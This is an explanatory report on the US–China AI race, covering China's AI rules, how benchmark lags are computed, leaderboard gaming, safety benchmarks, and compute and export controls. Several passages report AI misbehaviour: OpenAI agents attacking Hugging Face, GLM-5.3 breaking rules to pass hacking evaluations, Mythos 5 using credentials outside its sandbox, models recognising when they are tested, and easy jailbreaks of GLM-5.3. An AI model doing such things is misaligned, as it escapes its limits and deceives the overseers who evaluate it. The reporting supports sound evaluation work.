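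In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, fears that one country will mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. OpenAI needed days to trace the July attack to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have spent those days suspecting the American government. Xiao thinks a grand agreement is unrealistic and suggests smaller steps, such as joint exercises on system failures and a way for the two governments to contact each other when nobody knows who caused an incident.

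### Safety rules and safety practice

China has had binding rules on AI for longer than the United States has, although American opponents of regulation often say that China has no intention of regulating it. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry labels, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's metadata.

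These rules, including the demand for "core socialist values," mainly govern what AI tells the public. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. If the July attack, which began inside a developer's own test, had happened in China, it would therefore have started outside their scope. Political control also does little to stop other kinds of misuse, because a model that avoids criticizing the Communist Party may still help somebody plan a cyberattack. DeepSeek operates under these rules, yet its models did badly in the US government's jailbreaking test.

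The Chinese plans are also confusing because the word 安全 means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). The translator of the AI Plus plan had to choose between them each time the word appeared. A promise to strengthen 安全 could mean better tests for loss of control or stricter censorship.

In the DigiChina forum, Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes China's approach as "trigger-based regulation," in which the state lets companies go ahead and intervenes quickly when a concrete problem appears. This suits fraud and deepfakes, but it would work poorly for an irreversible disaster. A general AI law might fill the gap. Work on one began in mid-2023, but China still does not have one.

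China's government has recently paid more attention to severe risks. In the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document from September 2026, explicitly includes loss of control. Officials have also announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party has its own reason to care, since it is unlikely to want machines it cannot control.

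Companies have been slower. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments, but few published results that outsiders could check. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

Several of the largest developers changed course in the autumn of 2026:

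| Company | Model | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 | Published an 81-page safety document that included outside tests for severe risks |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Paid an outside organization to assess whether the model could escape human control |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's hacking abilities |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security first, then released the trained parameters in stages |
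| Alibaba | Its latest flagship | Added safeguards and kept the more powerful version closed |

Tencent's case is the best documented. On November 4 Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, along with Hy4's parameters. By December 1 it had published a card with independent tests, and Thorbecke says no other major Chinese company had yet included tests of this kind. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data, as Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*. For an open-weight model, this is probably more useful than training it to refuse, because users who download the model can often remove its refusals but would need to train it further to add the missing knowledge.

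Chinese researchers are looking for the same dangers as their American counterparts. A Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients for losing control were already present and measurable. The result also reflects badly on the industry, because the models were already public. The companies' new measures are voluntary and a few months old at most, and it is too early to know whether the companies will keep them the next time two models compete closely.

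### What would show a change of intentions

The evidence fits a government that wants AI throughout its economy and army, wants to stop depending on American chips, and regards AGI as an interesting possibility. It can't show what Xi Jinping says in private or what he would do if AGI seemed close. But some signs of a shift toward a race for AGI would be visible from outside. The government might set a date for reaching AGI or give a large share of the country's best chips to a single developer. It might also stop companies from releasing open-weight models, since a country that expected a decisive advantage would not want to give it away. Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest model closed is not enough to show such a shift, because a company can also earn more from a closed model.

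The United States could have reason to race even if China is not racing to build AGI. If American companies paused for a year while Chinese companies continued at their present pace, the Chinese companies could overtake them without any central plan. But if Beijing is not racing to build AGI, Washington has less reason to fear that a few weeks of safety testing would determine which country dominates the century.

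## How benchmark scores are turned into a national lead

How much a few weeks of safety testing would hurt the United States depends on how far ahead its companies are. Published estimates of the gap between the best closed models, which are American, and their open-weight or Chinese competitors range from about two to ten months. Analysts can't observe this gap directly, so they choose tasks, score models on them, combine the scores into an index, pick a model to represent each side and convert the difference into months. Any of these choices can change the estimate.

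### From a test to an index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes one of the most quoted indexes. In August 2026 its Intelligence Index combined nine tests, according to the company's *GLM-5.3 (max)*. They included Humanity's Last Exam, scientific programming, banking tasks and work at a computer's command line. Someone who cared mainly about medicine or hacking would have chosen different tests.

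Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model, including the prompt and the effort setting. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testers used a special prompt from the developer, Zhipu, for the mathematics tests. Without it, the model's scores were 5–10% lower. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, produced 170 million tokens (pieces of words) on Artificial Analysis' tests at its highest effort setting, compared with a median of 72 million.

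The simplest index is an average. CAISI instead uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Because this method accounts for how hard each test was, CAISI can compare models given different tests. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10.

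In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. That sounds like a rout, but on some of the tests the two models were almost level. Averaging the nine scores in groups of three shows how much the choice of tasks matters:

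| Tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| Two science tests and a public software test | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| Hacking, abstract reasoning and a private software test | 76% | 41% | 35 points |

A newspaper could accurately report that China has caught up in mathematics or that it is far behind in hacking.

### Sixty-four days or ninety-three

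Raschka wanted to compare models over several years, but Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its main index from one version to the next. He therefore used its Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. The figures for December 2026 work out as follows:

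| Date in 2026 | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, closed) | At least 323 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, closed) | At least 337 |
| November 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, open-weight) | 337 |
| December 1 | Ergo (Amazon, open-weight) | 323 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that had come out on September 1, so it was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag will keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

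The same calculation puts China ahead if it includes only open-weight models. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, 84 days further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When closed models are included, the United States leads by three months.

News reports often present the gap between open and closed models as a gap between countries. Mozilla, a software organization that campaigns for open AI, estimated in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Tom's Hardware reported this under the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which turned it into a gap between China and the United States. The headline has some basis, since the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it would have been wrong if a Chinese company had been keeping a better model closed.

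Mozilla's calculation also shows why months are an awkward unit. It used data from METR, which measures how long a task a model can finish half of the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If closed models improved faster, so that the length doubled every three months, the same difference in ability would amount to a lead of only 2.4 months. A lead measured in months can therefore shrink even though the follower is no closer in ability. If the leader paused to work on safety, a follower improving at this faster pace would catch up sooner.

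### Why the estimates disagree

Other analysts ask roughly the same question about different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's separate index for cybersecurity in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

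| Source | Model or models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 in December |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
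| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different models at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six months after CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Raschka and CAISI could both be right.

That can't explain why estimates for a single model differ so much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. CAISI estimates about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about six for GLM-5.2. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, its model was only about two months behind.

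The most likely reason is that developers' models do better on tests the developers can see. Public questions may end up in the training data, or a company may train its model on similar ones. CAISI included a software test that it built and has never published. On this test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older, scored 60%. Zhipu had ranked GLM-5.2 above a later Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, in coding ability. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

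This doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Private tests may also involve different kinds of tasks, such as producing a long piece of work instead of a short answer, and open-weight models may be worse at those. Private tests are still the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work. On that basis, a general lead of about six months is more believable than one of two or three months, although CAISI's latest overall estimate is for a model released in June.

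CAISI is not neutral, because a large American lead suits its mission. Its parent agency, NIST, has a page titled with the center's new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, that lists "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the center's tasks. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

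Extending a trend line makes the numbers look more certain than they are. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the gap on Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that the gap would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin didn't believe this, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months the whole time. On December 3, Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days. SemiAnalysis compares older models on the benchmarks that mattered when they came out, instead of using one fixed set of tests for the whole period.

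The choice of estimate affects policy because a delay for compulsory testing would use up a larger share of a two-month lead (Raschka's estimate at release) than of an eight-month lead (CAISI's). People arguing for or against testing can each quote the estimate that helps their case.

### What this way of counting rewards

A lag measured in months depends on release dates as well as capability. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but waited two weeks to publish the parameters because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Raschka's method adds those two weeks to the lag. The method also excludes unreleased models, so China looks closer when an American developer holds back its best model for safety reasons.

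Benchmarks also favor skills that are easy to score. A computer can check whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct. It is much harder to score whether a model gives good advice over several months, or whether a hospital benefits from using it. Companies that want a high rank therefore have a reason to work on the first kind of skill, even if customers need the second.

A model's rank attracts more attention than how far it is behind the leader. Six days after GLM-5.2 came out, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model's "Global No 2 ranking" had set off an exchange between Elon Musk and Zhipu's founder about how soon China could close the gap. About two weeks later, CAISI put the same model level with an American one from the previous December. A rank doesn't measure the gap to the leader, and the number of rivals in between depends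 on how many models each company chooses to release.

Rankings then reach politicians, who add the rivalry framing. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses use Chinese models. It compares these models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. The first remedy it lists is an American alternative. The report also says that much of China's apparent progress comes from extracting capabilities from American models. If so, a three-month lag partly measures how fast Chinese developers can copy, and would be little evidence of how they would do without American models to copy.

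### When the score is wrong

Scores on some leaderboards shouldn't be taken at face value. Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question and asks them to vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a few preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

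Every score contains some luck, so the best of many attempts tends to be a lucky one. When Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, testing 10 versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, which would look like a clear advantage. They also submitted real models to the Arena and found that a company could gain this way even if its versions were identical or nearly so. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, but anyone can check the statistical argument.

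A benchmark can be scored fairly and still not be valid, meaning that it doesn't measure what it claims to. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so for many of the others, readers could not tell a real difference from chance.

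One of their examples is the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. CAISI uses a mock version with 30 problems, on which GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by three percentage points, or about one problem.

Quality control is improving slowly. Epoch AI has begun to review other people's benchmarks. In its latest eight reviews, one benchmark passed, three had flaws, and four did not come with enough information to judge (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

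Models sometimes reach the right answer by breaking the rules of a test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some of the evaluations the security company Irregular used to test its hacking skills. Unless somebody reads the logs, such a success looks the same as a legitimate one.

A single correct answer is also weak evidence that a model will be right the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google tested this by giving 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. They wrote these by building on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model got credit for a question only if it also answered correctly on repeated tries and in slightly different versions.

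Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from problems with visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. The questions came from known failures, so the 14% failure rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. But the result is still a serious problem for anyone who infers national power from a leaderboard, because an army or a bank needs a model that works every time, and two countries with the same best scores could differ greatly in reliability.

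### Safety as another score

Benchmarks are most useful for safety when they measure dangerous capabilities. In ExploitBench, for instance, a model must build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. According to CAISI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. In a later joint assessment with AISI, CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32%.

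Results like these can change how a company releases a model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 ranked behind only two American models on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu held back that model's parameters for two weeks. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for such a delay.

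The delay did not make the model safe. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They are judging a competitor's model, but CAISI had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 tasks that asked it to build a working attack without giving a reason, so a company that published only the first result would appear to have solved the problem.

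In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised a broader doubt about whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They collected many models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of these scores that captured the most variation between models, about three quarters of it. This gave each model one capability score. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

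Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, where 1 would mean an identical order. Tests of moral knowledge gave similar results. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher "safety" score and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Tests of bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and resistance to jailbreaking were less closely tied to capability. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

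A property can be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability; it is good, for example, if better models repeat fewer falsehoods. But a benchmark for such a property can't show whether safety research achieved anything, because the score would have risen without that research.

More recent results suggest that some kinds of dangerous behavior can change separately from capability. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for testing, and recorded how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newer model is better at finding software flaws, so the improvement didn't come from making it less capable. CAISI found that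 GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking by outsiders better than other open-weight models, but answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American ones.

Some safeguards count as failures on a capability index. A refusal earns no points, so CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards before measuring their capabilities. Moonshot's decision to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities would probably make China look further behind on a cybersecurity index. A company that cares only about its rank therefore has a reason not to make such reductions.

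### Models that recognize a test

A safety test is only informative if the model would behave the same way outside it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 datasets, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

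Newer models often raise the possibility that they are being tested without being prompted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2, the model that did so well in the sandbox, considered that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

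A careful model might consider that it is being tested without behaving better as a result. The 3.1% figure doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or compare them with records of ordinary use, but if a model suspects a test in almost every case, they have few runs without that suspicion to compare.

A model that recognizes a test may still behave badly during it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July expected an automated scorer to check their work.

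## How chips and data centers became the measure of power

Compute came to stand for national strength in AI for two reasons. One is that chips are physical objects, so governments can count them and stop them at a border, while benchmark scores depend on who picks the test. The other is a pattern that researchers found in 2020.

### Why more compute means better models

Companies train a language model to predict the next token in a text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Amodei found that the prediction error falls steadily as training compute grows, by about 11% for every tenfold increase. This relationship, called a scaling law, held across a more than millionfold range of compute, so a developer could estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

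A training run needs roughly this much compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For every token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, then about twice as much work to adjust the parameters. A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so 10,000 of them would train the model in a month.

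A scaling law predicts how large a model's errors will be when it guesses text, but not when the model will start finding security flaws. Still, larger training runs have usually produced more useful models. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress." *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) extends this claim to geopolitics, arguing that "AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power." The geopolitical claim also assumes that better models make a country stronger, an assumption that comes from the rivalry framing.

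### Who has the chips

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It estimates China's buildout at 15–20% of the American level, which implies American spending of roughly $700 billion to $930 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

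Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI could use customs records to estimate where they end up. It estimated that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese site Yam News reported in October 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China had little more than half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

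Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's.

Cottier and Bye (2026) used this unit in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* to compare one of China's largest AI data centers with the largest in the world. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat they could remove and therefore how much power the buildings could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site holds about 113,000 chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

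Horinger had about 7% as much computing power as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger had only about 5.5% as much. Even the top of Cottier and Bye's range would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

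Two sites are too few to represent two countries, but a wider count shows a similar pattern. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that three of the 60 largest AI data centers are in China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China far behind the rich democracies in chips but ahead of them in energy, so electricity isn't what holds China back.

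### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies may sell abroad.

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October–November 2023 | Covered more equipment and countries, and required licenses for sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches |
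| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for chips worldwide |
| April 2025 | Restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of the much faster H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for data centers that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies |

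The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, was the most ambitious of these. It also covered the trained parameters of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Countries that accepted security conditions would have had access to the large clusters of chips needed for training, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. Chipmakers and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with most of it.

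The reversals on Nvidia's sales are harder to explain as a strategy based on compute. In April 2025 the government restricted a chip that Nvidia had deliberately slowed down. Nine months later it opened the way for the H200, which has more than six times the peak speed. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, including enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States and checks on customers.

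Renting had been legal all along. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as a way to close this gap.

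The rule applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running nonstop, that many chips would take a little over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The limit allows ordinary business use and small experiments but blocks frontier training.

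Data centers that already exceed the rule's threshold have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fears that buyers there will pass them on. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, which had tried to control where chips went worldwide.

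### Deny the chips or sell them

Amodei has argued since January 2025 that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wants Washington to talk to Beijing about safety while still "holding the line on export controls." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argues that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips will write their software for Huawei's, and that Huawei will then sell the chips and software together to the rest of the world.

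Amodei has the better evidence about quantity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, because an H200 is about as fast as an H100, and all the Ascend 910B and 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 add up to less than 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

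The evidence for Huang's view comes from China's home market. Domestic chips now make up more than half of it, although developers still prefer Nvidia for frontier training, as Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones. The software for these chips should improve as more people use them, but it is now buggy, unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

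Huang's prediction about exports has not come true yet. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). More Nvidia sales to China might even let Huawei export sooner, because Chinese buyers would leave more of its chips for foreign customers. Huang could reply that Huawei's shortage will end, and that by the time it can export, Chinese developers will no longer need Nvidia. But Beijing wants its own chips in any case, so American sales would probably only slightly delay Chinese developers' move away from Nvidia.

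Both men have money at stake. Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when it sold none of the chips in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Anthropic, which rents capacity at Colossus 2, competes with Chinese developers for customers and with other buyers for scarce chips. If Nvidia sold three million chips to China, Anthropic would face stronger rivals and possibly higher prices.

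The controls will probably reduce how much compute Chinese companies have over the next two or three years, but they may not reduce what those companies can build by a similar amount.

### What a chip count misses

Goujon and colleagues rate the two sides about equal in AI models despite the wide gap in chips. These ratings seem to contradict each other, but a large shortage of compute can translate into a fairly short delay. Suppose that China has a seventh of the American total, that both countries use the same share for training, and that training efficiency triples every year. World capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3.3 ≈ 10 a year, and the follower is behind by

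ln(7.2) / ln(9.9) ≈ 0.86 years

or about ten months. That matches the highest published estimates of the American lead, and most estimates are lower.

Using chip counts to measure AI power relies on rough assumptions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute is used outside frontier labs, so a country could have many chips and no frontier model. A company could also put more chips into one training run than a rival that has more chips in total.

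Chinese companies can also gain capability without owning more chips by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The follower benefits from the leader's training run while paying for a much smaller one. Chip controls don't address this, and anyone who judges the follower by its chip count will overestimate how efficient its methods are.

Smuggled chips don't appear in official figures either. The October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, nearly as many as Horinger has. Rented chips do appear, but under the wrong country. Until November, a Malaysian data center full of Nvidia chips counted as Malaysian capacity even if a Chinese company used all of it.

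A chip's peak speed also doesn't fully determine how fast it can run a large model, because the chip can spend much of its time waiting for the model's parameters to move in and out of memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew only 2.6-fold.

Huawei is weakest in memory. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, thinks comparing single chips underestimates China, because Huawei can link thousands of weak chips into one fast system. Huawei does build clusters of 15,488 chips, but linking chips doesn't increase the number it can produce.

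### Cheaper to run, not cheaper to train

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost a model 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science test. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents a question. People often take falling prices like these as proof that compute matters less.

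The cost of achieving a given test score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only about fivefold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium at first. Earlier estimates quoted in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

This is the cost of using a finished model and excludes training. What people pay per question also depends on competition and on how much money companies are willing to lose. Cheaper use lets a country with few chips offer last year's capabilities to many more people, but the country may still be unable to afford to train next year's best model. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year even as prices fall sharply, because it trains larger models and people use them more.

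The two costs do affect each other. Developers use models to write some of their training data, so cheaper answers make training cheaper too. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) notes that the leading models are also getting cheaper, which he thinks makes open models less of a threat to the leading companies.

### Thresholds that stay put while models improve

Compute is also useful for safety rules because developers know before training roughly how much they will use. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. California's law for frontier developers sets its threshold at 10^26.

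DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. R1, which Andreessen called a Sputnik moment, would have fallen below both laws' thresholds, although European officials can also designate smaller models.

Better methods make this problem worse. If training efficiency triples every year, a model just below a threshold *T* will match a model that uses *C* FLOP today after

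*t* = ln(*C* / *T*) / ln(3)

years. For three sizes of model, this gives:

| Training compute today | Wait for a model just under 10^25 FLOP | Wait for a model just under 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 years | None |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |

A model with twice the threshold's compute is less than eight months ahead of unregulated models. If it can help somebody build a biological weapon, an unregulated model could do the same within a year.

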